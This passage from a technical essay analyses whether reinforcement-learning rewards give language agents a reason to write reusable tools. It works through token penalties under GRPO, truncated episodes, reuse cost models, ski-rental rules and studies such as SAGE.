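Now suppose the designers subtract 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens. A correct attempt at the three-statement task scores 0.94 by hand and 0.935 with a new helper. If all eight attempts succeed, four of each kind, the mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.0025. The advantages are +1 for working by hand and −1 for writing the helper. The agent is no longer indifferent, and training pushes it away from writing the helper.

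When every attempt succeeds, the penalty could be a hundred times smaller and the advantages would be almost the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When some attempts fail, the differences in success far outweigh the penalty. If one attempt of each kind fails, the gap between a successful attempt by hand and a successful one with the helper shrinks from 2 to about 0.01. The pressure against building a helper is therefore strongest on tasks that the agent already does reliably, which include the routine work where tools would help most. This pressure depends on the version of the algorithm, since Wang and colleagues' baseline leaves out the division and would give advantages of only +0.0025 and −0.0025.

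Li and colleagues warn that a plain token penalty discourages every step, including necessary ones. Their own method, HERO, applies a penalty only when more than 60% of the attempts at a task succeed, and it compares each attempt's token use with the median for attempts that had the same outcome. It never gives a successful attempt a negative advantage. With HERO, the largest model used 2.7 million tokens per task and solved 60.6% of tasks, which was fewer tokens and a higher success rate than with ordinary GRPO.

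The ledger helper still becomes rarer despite these protections. Applying HERO's formulas to the same eight successes, without a separate term for individual turns, gives the attempts by hand an advantage of +0.3 and those with the helper an advantage of 0. Training therefore reduces the helper's use indirectly, by making work by hand more likely.

Other designs penalize extra steps. *SlimSearcher* (2026) describes training for web agents in which a correct answer earns less as the cost of its tool calls rises above that of the cheapest attempt in the batch. Writing and testing a helper takes extra calls, so this reward would also discourage building one that is useful only in later tasks. Developers have good reasons to want cheaper agents, but a penalty that covers only the current task leaves out the calls a helper could save later.

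### Ending an episode or cutting it off

An episode can stop because there is no more reward to earn or because it reaches a time limit set by the designers. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, calls the first case termination and the second truncation. In its example of a racing game, an agent whose episode terminates after a set number of laps should drive to do well over exactly those laps, but if the software truncates the episode there, the agent should drive as if the race were going on.

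The difference lies in what the training algorithm adds at the end. At a termination it adds nothing. At a truncation it adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed. Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state s at time t as

v(s) = E[G + γ^(T−t) × v(S_T)]

where G is the reward collected up to the cut-off at time T, S_T is the state at that moment, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The second term is missing when an episode terminates.

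That term can restore the incentive to write a tool. In this example, the ledger agent has finished its first three statements, and 27 more will come from the same supplier. The example ignores the discount and assumes for now that the agent would do all later work by hand unless it already had a helper. With the helper, the first task uses 6,500 tokens and future work is estimated to use 13,500, for a total of 20,000. Without it, the figures are 6,000 and 54,000, for a total of 60,000. The helper therefore adds 500 tokens to the first task but saves an estimated 40,000 overall.

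The gain from writing the helper in the first task shrinks as the agent improves. If the agent would otherwise write it in the second task, waiting means using only 18,500 tokens on future tasks, for a total of 24,500. Writing it one task earlier still saves 4,500 tokens, the saving on the first three statements, which is enough to favor writing it now.

Pardo and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where one goal gave 50 points, another gave 20, and each move lost 1 point. Episodes lasted three steps. An agent that knew how much time remained and treated the limit as the end of the task stayed still when it couldn't reach a goal in time. An agent that added the estimated value of continuing past the cut-off learned to head for the 50-point goal even from cells where it couldn't arrive within the episode. It accepted the penalty for moves whose reward lay beyond the boundary, as an agent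 does when it writes a tool for later tasks.

Similarly, the one-legged robot could hop for at least a million steps after training on episodes of only 200 steps with the estimate added. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later reported significant improvements from the same technique on other simulated robots, and noted that researchers often overlook or fail to document how they handle time limits. All this evidence comes from movement tasks and small games, where good estimates of future reward are much easier to learn than they would be for office work.

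Using the technique with language agents would take several changes. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* explains that GRPO does not use a value model, the separate network that predicts future reward. GRPO therefore has no estimate to add. A developer would have to train a value model that could predict how much a tool library's contents would contribute to future reward. The library would also have to carry over into later tasks during training, or the value model would have no data to learn from. A poor estimate could reward the agent for filling the library with useless tools.

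The developer would also have to choose the right boundary to treat as a cut-off. Wang and colleagues' baseline marked overlong attempts as completed, treating a truncation as a termination. Correcting that would give the agent credit for the unfinished part of the current task, but none for next week's statements. To count those, the developer has to treat a finished task as an interruption in the company's continuing work. The designers might still call each task an episode, but the incentivized episode, in Carlsmith's sense, would be longer.

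### What agents build within a task

Agents write plenty of code for use within a single task. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model only a command line to start with and told it that it could write its own tools. After each step, the system reminded the model to consider whether a new tool would help. It also told the model that tools didn't need to be general, and discarded them after each task.

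With the reminders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet made an average of 3.28 tools per task and solved 76% of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Without them, it made 2.92 tools per task and solved 64%, and without tool-making it solved 62%. One typical tool edited files and printed a warning when the text to replace wasn't there, whereas the standard command fails silently. Another displayed library catalog records in a readable form.

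The main benefit of these tools was a higher success rate. On all 500 problems, Sonnet's success rate rose from 70.6% to 75.4% while its average cost rose from $0.56 to $0.68, or about $2.50 for each additional problem solved. With GPT-5, the success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points and the average cost fell by a cent. A per-task reward for success would favor such tools. But the success rate of the smallest model tested, GPT-5 Nano, fell from 44% to 14% on the 50-problem set, often because the model got stuck in a loop.

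More recent agents also save scripts during long desktop jobs. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a command line and a folder to work in, and ran it on 105 tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. The agent saved at least one script in 89 of the tasks and 776 files in total, but ran only 192 of these files, about a quarter, more than once.

The other three-quarters may still have been worth making. One script combined all the images on a desktop into a single picture so that the agent could look for medical records in all of them at once. Because it handled many files, one run could save as much work as the script took to write. Some of the repeated runs, meanwhile, may have been retests after a bug fix. The number of runs is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs a tool did.

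Agents also miss chances to reuse code that would help within the same task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for scripts that shared at least 60% of their lines with an earlier script from the same task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote such near-copies in about 21% of 300 tasks, where they accounted for 1% of the cost. The simpler mini-SWE-agent wrote them in 51% to 68% of tasks, depending on the model, and they accounted for 8% to 10% of the cost.

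Between 40% and 49% of the near-copies came immediately after the script they resembled, usually because the agent made a small revision by retyping the whole script. Others came many steps later, when the saved file was easy to overlook in a long record. A per-task penalty on tokens would give agents a reason to stop retyping scripts, since the wasted tokens would lower the reward for the same episode. The break-even rule describes what the reward favors, but current agents follow it only loosely.

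### Could habit be enough?

A model may write reusable code out of habit, whatever its reward. Models learn from human code, much of it written by programmers who put repeated steps into functions and save them for later, so an agent could have picked up the habit before it was trained on tasks.

The limited evidence suggests that the habit is easy to change. When Hu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both agent programs, it wrote about 0.4 near-copies per task in Claude Code and 2.5 in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code has a built-in instruction never to create files "unless they're absolutely necessary", and most of its near-copies were throwaway commands that it never saved. The programs also have different editing tools, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers added a short set of principles, including one to keep scripts and revise them, near-copies fell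 by 66% on 200 new tasks with Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent but hardly changed with Qwen-3.5 Plus.

Asking agents to build tools that outlast the task has had less effect. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a permanent folder and encouraged them to build tools for later tasks. Over 174 tasks in a simulated software company, Claude Opus 4.8 made 21 tools and GPT-5.5 made 12. Over 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, Opus made 32 and GPT-5.5 made 10. The agents used between 44% and 100% of these tools in a later task, but their scores did not detectably improve. On the professional tasks, runs that used such a tool took 63,000 more tokens on average than runs of the same tasks without the folder.

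An agent that makes few lasting tools isn't necessarily myopic, since the tools may not have been worth making. A test for myopia needs a tool whose value the tester knows in advance. The ledger example could work if the tester tells the agent either that the supplier is closing its account or that more statements will arrive every week.

| What drives the agent | Three statements, supplier leaving | Three statements, more every week | Ten statements, supplier leaving |
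|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | writes the helper | writes the helper | writes the helper |
| Token cost of this task only | works by hand | works by hand | writes the helper |
| Token cost including later tasks | works by hand | writes the helper | writes the helper |

Researchers could run this test on one model before, during and after per-task training, once with a reward for success alone and once with a token penalty. If the argument from the reward is right, a habit of writing helpers should largely survive training on success alone and fade when tokens are penalized. None of these studies makes that comparison. The comparison wouldn't need a big lab, since Li and colleagues trained models as small as 4 billion parameters on 640 tasks. If the model still wrote helpers for three statements after long training with the token penalty, habit would matter more than the per-task rule implies.

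## Forecasting reuse and deciding how general a tool should be

The myopia test in the ledger example works because the tester tells the agent how many more statements to expect. In ordinary work nobody does, so the agent needs a reuse forecast, an estimate of how often it will use a tool it hasn't written yet. The agent can partly control that number, because a tool that handles more kinds of cases will be used more often. The extra tokens needed to make a more general tool are its generality premium. In the ledger example, a helper that reads any supplier's format takes 20,000 tokens to make, 15,000 more than a helper for one supplier. It then uses 600 tokens per statement instead of 500.

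### What generality costs human programmers

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when companies began building libraries of components to share between products. Frakes and Terry, in *Software Reuse*, a survey from 1996, describe a model by Gaffney and Durek. It gives the cost of a product relative to writing all of its code from scratch:

C = (b + E/n − 1) × R + 1

R is the share of the product that consists of reused code. E is the cost of writing a reusable component relative to an ordinary one, and n is the number of uses that share this cost. The last term, b, is the cost of fitting the finished component into a product, relative to writing that part new. Reuse pays when C is below 1, which happens when

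n > E / (1 − b)

R drops out, which leaves the same break-even formula as for tools, with costs measured in units of an ordinary component's cost. E is the making cost, and 1 − b is the saving per use.

The usual values are 1.5 for E and 0.2 for b. Frakes and Terry report that IBM used both, and that NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory also found that reusing a line of code costs a fifth as much as writing one. With these values, n must exceed 1.875, so a reusable component repays its cost at the second use.

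Both values hide a wide range. Rothenberger and Nazareth (2002), in *A Cost Benefit Model for Systematic Software Reuse*, list eight published estimates of the premium, which run from nothing to 120% of the ordinary cost. They adopt the median, a premium of one half. Gaffney and Durek themselves put b at 0.08 if programmers reuse the requirements and design along with the code, so that only testing remains, but at 0.85 if they reuse the code alone. Postmus (2009), in *The supply chain of enterprise software*, cites a later model that uses 0.67 for components whose source code somebody has to adapt. The break-even counts that follow are:

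| Cost of fitting the component in (b) | No premium (E = 1) | Usual premium (E = 1.5) | Highest premium (E = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 10 | 15 |

The cost of each use matters more than the premium, as it did for agents' tools. Companies' own estimates fall within the table's range. Managers at Toshiba thought a component would be profitable after three uses. In a project that Favaro analyzed in 1991, simple data structures had little or no premium and broke even after two uses, a graph component after about five, and the most complex component after thirteen.

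These figures are less precise than they look. According to Frakes and Terry, nobody had derived any of the cost-benefit models from data or validated them with data. Favaro's team had trouble measuring b because it was unclear whether to include the time programmers spent learning a component. An agent has to spend that learning time again on every task.

Postmus objects to the fixed multipliers for two further reasons. The cost of reusing a component often depends more on how many settings someone has to configure than on the component's size. Multiplying by 1.5 also assumes that programmers write the reusable version from scratch, when they often extend something reusable they already have.

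In the ledger example, the general helper takes four times as many tokens to make as the single-supplier one, a ratio well above the published range. The comparison isn't exact, because the general helper also has to handle formats the agent has never seen. If the ratio were 1.5, the general helper would take 7,500 tokens to make, and from the sixth statement on it would use fewer tokens in total than processing the statements by hand.

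### One helper or several

The general helper takes 20,000 tokens to write and saves 1,400 per statement, so it needs 15 statements to use fewer tokens than working by hand. The agent could also write a separate helper for each supplier. If every supplier sends five statements, writing a separate helper and using it five times takes 7,500 tokens. With four suppliers, separate helpers take 30,000 tokens in total and the general one takes 32,000. With five suppliers, the general helper takes 35,000 tokens, separate helpers take 37,500, and working by hand takes 50,000.

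The number of statements per supplier matters as much as the number of suppliers. If each supplier sends one statement, separate helpers aren't worth building, and the general helper needs 15 suppliers to beat handwork. If each sends 30, the general helper is the best option only with 11 or more suppliers, because it uses 100 more tokens per statement than a separate helper. At 50 or more statements per supplier, it is never the best option. A general tool is best for work with many variants that each come up a few times.

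The agent could also start with separate helpers and generalize later. Suppose it spends 15,000 tokens writing and using helpers for the first two of the five suppliers, then writes a general helper for the other three. If writing the general helper still takes 20,000 tokens, the total, including its use, is 44,000, more than either of the other two plans. If the agent can build on its existing helpers and the general one takes only 10,000 tokens to write, the total falls to 34,000, less than either. Whether to start narrow therefore depends on Postmus's second point, how much of the early work carries over.

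Broader tools can also work less well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested human-written skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent program. Skills of compact or standard length raised the pass rate by 19.0 and 21.5 percentage points, while comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. These averages compare different tasks, however, and the hardest tasks may have come with the most documentation. On 13 tasks the skills lowered the pass rate. In records of such failures, the researchers found skills that prescribed a single "correct" procedure but included neither the conditions for using it nor a simpler fallback.

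Small tools can be general. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote control programs for simulated robots and saved useful code in a library. Small control routines, such as ways of gripping an object, carried over to new tasks and even to a different simulator, but solutions to whole tasks didn't. One agent wrote a routine for pinching a bowl by its rim because the bowl was wider than the robot's gripper, and 66 later programs imported it. A routine like this gets many uses because many tasks contain the same small step. Judging by Favaro's simple components, making it reusable may take almost no extra effort.

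### Uncertain uses and stale tools

All of these counts assume that the statements will come and that the tool will go on working. Suppose instead that N more statements might arrive, each with probability q. Before each one after the first, there is also a chance d that the formats have changed for good and the tool has stopped working. The expected number of uses is

q × (1 − (1 − d)^N) / d

or simply q × N if tools never go stale. The tool is worth making, on average, if this number times the saving per use reaches the making cost. The table gives the number of possible statements the agent must foresee. It assumes that the agent notices a stale tool at once and goes back to handwork without wasting tokens.

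| Chance that each statement arrives | Chance of going stale between statements | Helper for one supplier | General helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| 50% | 0 | 7 | 29 |
| 100% | 5% | 4 | 25 |
| 50% | 5% | 8 | never |
| 100% | 10% | 4 | never |

Some entries are marked "never" because a tool that can go stale has a limited expected life. However many statements might arrive, the expected number of uses can't exceed q / d. With a 10% chance of going stale, that limit is ten uses, and the general helper needs more than fourteen. A tool that takes more effort to build therefore needs a stable environment as well as a lot of work to do. Using the same d for both helpers may slightly undervalue the general one, since some of the extra effort may go into making it cope when a supplier moves a column.

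The agent should go by the expected number of uses, which can be very different from the most likely number. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a supplier will send nothing more and a 20% chance that it will send 30 statements. The most likely number is zero, but the expected number is six, which would save 9,000 tokens, and the helper takes 5,000 tokens to write. Writing it is the right decision on average, though 80% of the time the agent will waste those 5,000 tokens.

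### Deciding without a forecast

Often the agent has no basis for any of these probabilities. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) explains the ski-rental problem, which computer scientists use to study this situation. A skier doesn't know how many days the skiing will last. Renting skis costs 1 unit a day and buying them costs b. The break-even rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. In the worst case, the skiing ends the day the skier buys, so the skier has spent 2b − 1 when b would have been enough. The skier therefore never pays more than twice what someone who knew the future would have paid. No rule that fixes the buying day in advance can guarantee a factor smaller than two for every value of b.

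For an agent, the equivalent of rent is the saving it forgoes on each job it does by hand. It should work by hand until the forgone savings reach the number of tokens needed to build the tool, and then build it. In the ledger example, the agent forgoes 1,500 tokens per statement. After four statements the total is 6,000, more than the 5,000 needed to write the helper, so the agent writes it when the fifth arrives. If the statements then stop, the agent has used 8,000 + 5,000 + 500 = 13,500 tokens, 1.8 times the 7,500 it would have used by writing the helper at the start. If thirty statements arrive in total, it uses 26,000 tokens instead of 20,000.

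A variant of the problem fits tools better, because a tool still takes some work to use and may not last. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for the Bahncard Problem* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies a traveler who can buy a German railway discount card. The card costs C, reduces every ticket to a fraction β of its price, and expires after a fixed time. The ledger helper is like a card with C = 5,000 and β = 0.25. Fleischer's rule, the best fixed one, is to buy the card once the traveler's recent full-price tickets, including the one now needed, come to C / (1 − β). It guarantees a factor of 2 − β, or 1.75 for the helper.

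The ledger agent's threshold is 6,667 tokens of work by hand, which it passes on the fourth statement. It would therefore write the helper one statement earlier than under the simpler rule. At worst, it would use 11,500 tokens when 7,000 would have been enough.

"Recent" means within one lifetime of the card. If suppliers change their formats about every three months, the agent should count only statements from the last three months, so ten statements spread over five years don't justify writing a helper.

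Choosing the moment at random improves the guarantee. In ski rental, the worst case is that the skiing ends just after the purchase, and nobody can plan for that to happen if the purchase day is random. The best random rule gives later days a higher probability and keeps the expected cost within e / (e − 1), or about 1.58, times the cost with hindsight. For the discount card, the factor is e / (e − 1 + β), or about 1.38 with the helper's figures. The guarantee covers only the average over the random choice, so a single draw can still turn out worse.

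All of these rules need a count that carries over from one episode to the next. Each statement takes the ledger agent 2,000 tokens by hand and 500 with the helper, so in a three-statement task it forgoes savings of 4,500 tokens, 500 fewer than it needs to make the helper. If the count restarts at zero with each task, it never reaches the threshold, and the guarantee no longer holds. After ten such tasks, the agent has used three times as many tokens as it needed to, and the ratio approaches four as the work continues.

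To keep the count, the agent needs only a line in a file recording how many statements it has converted for each supplier. But an agent trained with a per-task penalty on tokens would have reason to ignore the count, because when the fifth statement arrives, only two are left in that task.

### Adding a forecast

A good forecast lets the agent build sooner, but a bad one can lead to large losses. Kumar and colleagues begin with a skier who follows the forecast, buying skis on the first day if it predicts at least b days of skiing and otherwise always renting. This plan is optimal if the forecast is perfect. If the forecast is too high, the skier loses at most the price of the skis, but if it is too low, the loss has no limit because the skier keeps renting for as long as the season lasts.

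They let the forecast change the buying day but always keep one. The skier picks a λ between 0 and 1, with a lower λ meaning more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least b days, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ, both rounded up. The total cost is at most 1 + λ times the ideal if the forecast is perfect, and at most 1 + 1/λ times however wrong it is. With λ at one half, these factors are 1.5 and 3.

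With the same setting, the agent in the ledger example would write the helper after two statements if the forecast is favorable and after seven if it isn't. If thirty statements arrive, the agent uses 23,000 tokens with a favorable forecast, 26,000 under the rule without a forecast, and 30,500 with an unfavorable one, which is still about half of what doing everything by hand would take. If the forecast is favorable but only three statements arrive, the agent uses 9,500 tokens on work that would have taken 6,000 by hand.

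In Zhao and colleagues' rule, the traveler buys the card only if recent tickets and the forecast for the card's lifetime both reach the threshold. With the helper's figures, the guarantee improves from 1.75 to 1.6 when the forecast is perfect, but worsens to 4 when the forecast can be arbitrarily bad, because a forecast that is always too low keeps the agent working by hand forever. That seems a poor tradeoff for an agent whose forecasts nobody has checked, and even worse if its reward gives it a reason to bias them.

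A forecast can also assign a probability to each possible number of uses. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) describes a randomized rule that uses such a forecast to do better than the earlier methods at the same worst-case guarantee. However, *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that any rule that keeps its extra cost within the order of √b when the forecast is right must risk an extra cost of the order of b log b when the forecast is wrong.

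### How often agents reuse what they save

A forecaster with no other information can start from how often agents have reused tools in similar work. The earliest careful counts were close to zero. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) audited two systems that were reported to do better at mathematics by building libraries. LEGO-Prover used GPT-3.5 to collect more than 20,000 lemmas (small proved results) for use in computer-checked proofs. Only 1,233 reached the step that wrote the final proof, and in the published records only one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE used the small model CodeLlama-7B to write Python functions for math questions. In a rerun on 3,201 questions, it kept 15 functions, and correct solutions reused only two of them, three times in all.

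Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si returned to LEGO-Prover in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), running it with the newer models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model o3-mini. The models sometimes copied a lemma from the library into a proof, but no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. The researchers also checked whether the models adapted old lemmas, and found no sign of this across problems.

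LEGO-Prover still seemed to beat a simpler method when both made the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing, or fourteen times with o3-mini. On a tenth of the test problems, o3-mini solved 27.8% with LEGO-Prover and 19.4% with the simpler method. When both methods used the same amount of computing, LEGO-Prover's figure dropped to 15.3%.

TroVE's advantage also came from extra tries. Its developers had reported 20% accuracy, against 12% for a baseline without a library. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the baseline the same 15 tries per question as TroVE, and it reached 24%. TroVE reached 25% after they fixed a bug that had lowered its accuracy, but the difference was not significant.

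These results are a reason not to judge a library by accuracy alone. They are weaker evidence about reuse in general, because all the models tested are now well behind the best and the tasks were unfavorable to tools. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected in 2024 that the math questions were too varied, and that standard Python libraries already covered whatever the questions had in common. A company that receives the same supplier's statements every week would probably have many more chances to reuse a tool.

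Tools that more recent models write for themselves have still done badly on first use. Li, Liu and colleagues had three agents write their own skills and then solve each task with those skills alone. Their pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human-written skills raised their pass rates by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes writing them displaced work on the task, and sometimes the agent confidently wrote skills that were wrong. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, but the agents and tasks have changed since then, so the difference doesn't show a trend.

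This experiment gave each skill only one task to help with, so it gives little evidence about tools that many tasks share. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment work, found the same weakness when an agent had to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem within 12 turns. It notes that such skills might still be useful if they persisted and the agent could correct them over time, but it didn't test this.

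Systems that keep their tools now do reuse them. In SEAR, three runs of Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different skills 660 times over the first half of the hardest set of tasks, an average of 3.3 times each. *SkillCraft* (2026) reports averages of 2.3 to 3.0 uses per skill on easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 on hard ones, though its tasks repeat the same operations by design. If those tools had the same break-even count as the ledger helper, which is four uses, many would fall just short of it.

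But agents use their libraries unevenly, which the averages don't show. In SEAR, the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses, and the finished programs imported only 16% to 21% of the skill modules in a library. Reuse also varies by model. Of the skills DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote, it never reused 51% to 71%. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and used it often, while the much older GPT-4o accumulated narrow skills that it rarely used.

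Two other papers measure how often agents fetch something from their library. In a test with the image editor GIMP, *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) found that 43.3% of recorded skill calls fetched a skill that came from a different task. *LAGO* (2026) found that 79% to 86% of the routines its agents ran came from the library rather than being newly created. Both papers caution that fetching a tool doesn't prove that it helped.

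SEAR has better evidence on that point, because Wang, Li and colleagues also ran the agents without a library. Across more than 1,500 pairs of runs, having a library raised success by 8 to 10 points, but the effect depended heavily on the library's contents. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that Opus wrote. A forecast of how often an agent will use a tool is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how good the tool is.

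### Forecasting too high and too low

For a single tool, forecasting too little reuse can waste more tokens than forecasting too much. If the ledger agent writes a helper for a supplier who sends only one statement, it uses 5,500 tokens instead of 2,000. The most it can waste is the 5,000 tokens needed to write the helper. If it expects no more statements and thirty arrive, working by hand uses 40,000 more tokens than the helper would have, and each further statement adds 1,500.

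That comparison assumes the agent never reconsiders. If it keeps a count across tasks and builds the tool after four statements, underestimating reuse loses it at most the 6,000 tokens it would have saved on those four. The two mistakes then waste about the same number of tokens, so their frequency matters more. Agents use the tools in their libraries unevenly, which suggests that an agent that writes a tool at every opportunity will overestimate reuse most of the time. Each unused tool also makes the library harder to search.

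Suppose ten suppliers each send a first statement, nine of them never write again, and the tenth goes on to send thirty in all.

| What the agent does | Tokens for all 39 statements |
|---|---|
| Works by hand throughout | 78,000 |
| Writes a helper for every supplier at the first statement | 69,500 |
| Keeps a count and writes a helper at a supplier's fifth statement | 44,000 |
| Writes the general helper at the start | 43,400 |
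| Knows in advance which supplier will return | 38,000 |

Keeping a count captures most of the possible saving without a forecast, because the suppliers who don't return never reach the threshold. The general helper does slightly better here but risks more. If the tenth supplier had also stopped after one statement, the agent with the general helper would have used 26,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for the agent keeping a count.

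## Stretching the episode over several tasks

Developers can give an agent a reason to write tools for later tasks by extending the episode over several tasks. Training then adds up the rewards from all of them, so tokens saved in a later task can offset tokens used in an earlier one.

The episode may not have to be long. If one supplier sends all the statements in the ledger example, two tasks are enough for a new helper to save tokens, since they take 12,000 tokens by hand and 8,000 with the helper. If every task brings a new supplier, a helper for one supplier is used at most three times, and only the general helper can save tokens. It needs 15 statements to break even, so the episode must cover five tasks, which take 30,000 tokens by hand and 29,000 with the general helper.

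Total token use over a longer period also depends on whether the agent keeps its tool library from one episode to the next. The table shows how many tokens an agent uses over ten tasks if it knows what work each episode contains and minimizes its token use within that episode.

| Tasks per episode | One supplier, library kept | One supplier, library wiped | New supplier every task, library kept | New supplier every task, library wiped |
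|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 38,000 | 58,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 38,000 | 38,000 |

With one supplier and a persistent library, two-task episodes do as well as ten-task episodes. The agent writes the helper in the first episode and inherits it in the other four. If the developer wipes the library between episodes, the agent writes the same helper five times. Some agent software offers both settings. In *Prime Agent* (2026), the skills an agent saves normally belong to one session, and only entries that someone explicitly makes global remain available to later sessions.

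The tasks in an episode also have to need the same tool. If two suppliers alternate, a two-task episode contains three statements from each, and the agent processes them all by hand. A third task adds three more statements from the first supplier, and the three tasks together take 18,000 tokens by hand but 14,000 with a helper for the first supplier's statements. Researchers who train agents on several tasks at a time therefore choose similar tasks.

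### Training on pairs of tasks

Wang and colleagues, whose agent wrote the Spotify login function, published their training method, SAGE, in December 2025. It trains the agent on chains of two similar tasks. AppWorld's 750 tasks suit this because they come from 250 scenarios, each with three tasks that have similar instructions but different simulated users. In one scenario, the agent has to text the user's parents and siblings who have no account with the payment app Venmo. In the next task, it has to do the same for siblings and roommates. After training, the agent wrote five functions during the first task, for jobs such as logging in and finding contacts, and called them one after another in the next.

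The agent starts each chain with an empty library, and the functions it saves in the first task are available in the second. The rewards for the two tasks are

R₁ = r₁ + s₁ × s₂ × u

R₂ = r₂ + s₂ × u

Here r is the share of a task's tests that the agent passed, and s is 1 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. The last factor, u, is 1 if the agent used a function from the first task in the second. The reward for the first task therefore depends partly on what happens in the second. (An agent that ends a task without writing any code also loses a point.)

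Suppose all eight attempts at a chain succeed at both tasks, and in four of them the agent writes a function in the first task and reuses it in the second. The first task's reward is 2 in those four attempts and 1 in the others. SAGE subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If each task were rewarded only for its own success, all eight advantages would be zero. SAGE reinforces everything the agent did in the first task of the four attempts with reuse, including writing the function.

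Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on 168 tasks, grouped into scenarios of three. A scenario counts as solved only if the agent completes all three tasks.

| Training | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 3,613 |
| Imitation only, with a library | 55.2% | 41.7% | 1,340 |
| Imitation, then GRPO without a library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 1,284 |
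| Imitation, then SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 1,475 |
| The same SAGE model, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 1,937 |

SAGE used 59% fewer tokens than GRPO, but the chains of tasks don't explain the reduction. Before the reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained the model to imitate 1,129 successful examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Imitation alone cut token use to 1,340 per task, and SAGE then raised it slightly. When GRPO started from the same imitation-trained model, with no library, it used the fewest tokens of all.

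The higher success rates are better evidence that the chains help. SAGE's success rate was 5.9 percentage points higher on tasks and 9.5 points higher on scenarios than that of GRPO from the same starting point. On a harder test set that required apps absent from training, SAGE solved 50.1% of tasks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO without imitation.

Emptying the library hardly changed the share of tasks solved, so most of that gain must come from the model's parameters. But it reduced the share of scenarios solved by 5.9 points and raised token use by 31%. The agent writes functions as it works in both conditions, so this comparison measures the benefit of keeping them. It doesn't show whether the functions saved more tokens than it took to write them.

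### Credit for success and credit for reuse

Wang and colleagues also kept the two-task chains and changed only the reward. In the outcome-based version, each task gets only its own score. Functions still carry over to the second task, but the first task gets no credit for how the second turns out, so in Carlsmith's terms the incentivized episode is still one task. In the chain-based version, both tasks get an extra point if the agent completes both, whether or not it reuses a function.

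| Reward | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| Chain-based | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 | 1,361 |
| SAGE's bonus for reuse | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

The chain-based reward is the closest of the three to a plain two-task episode, and it did no better than per-task credit. The agent trained with it solved slightly fewer tasks and slightly more scenarios, but both differences are small compared with the variation between test runs. It also reused functions less than the agent trained with the outcome-based reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training the agent often completed both tasks without reusing anything, and that the bonus reinforced this behavior.

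If all eight attempts succeed, and four reuse a function while four don't, all eight get the chain-based bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it. Lengthening the episode gives the agent a reason to build a tool only if the tool changes the total reward, and here it often wouldn't. None of the three rewards depends on token use. A two-task episode with a token penalty, like the ledger agent's, would reward reuse even when every attempt succeeds, but this experiment didn't test one.

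SAGE's bonus avoids the problem by rewarding reuse directly. The bonus is rather crude, because a function that saves 1,500 tokens in the second task earns the same bonus as one that saves 50,000, and there is no penalty for the tokens used to write the function. It produced the most reuse and the fewest steps, but not the fewest tokens. Luck in training may also explain part of the differences between the rewards, since the reported variation comes only from testing each trained model three times.

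### Why three tasks did worse than two

SAGE's designers then put all three tasks of a scenario into one chain. With the longer chain, the agent solved 70.6% of tasks and 54.8% of scenarios, compared with 72.0% and 60.7% with chains of two. Token use rose from 1,475 to 2,585 per task.

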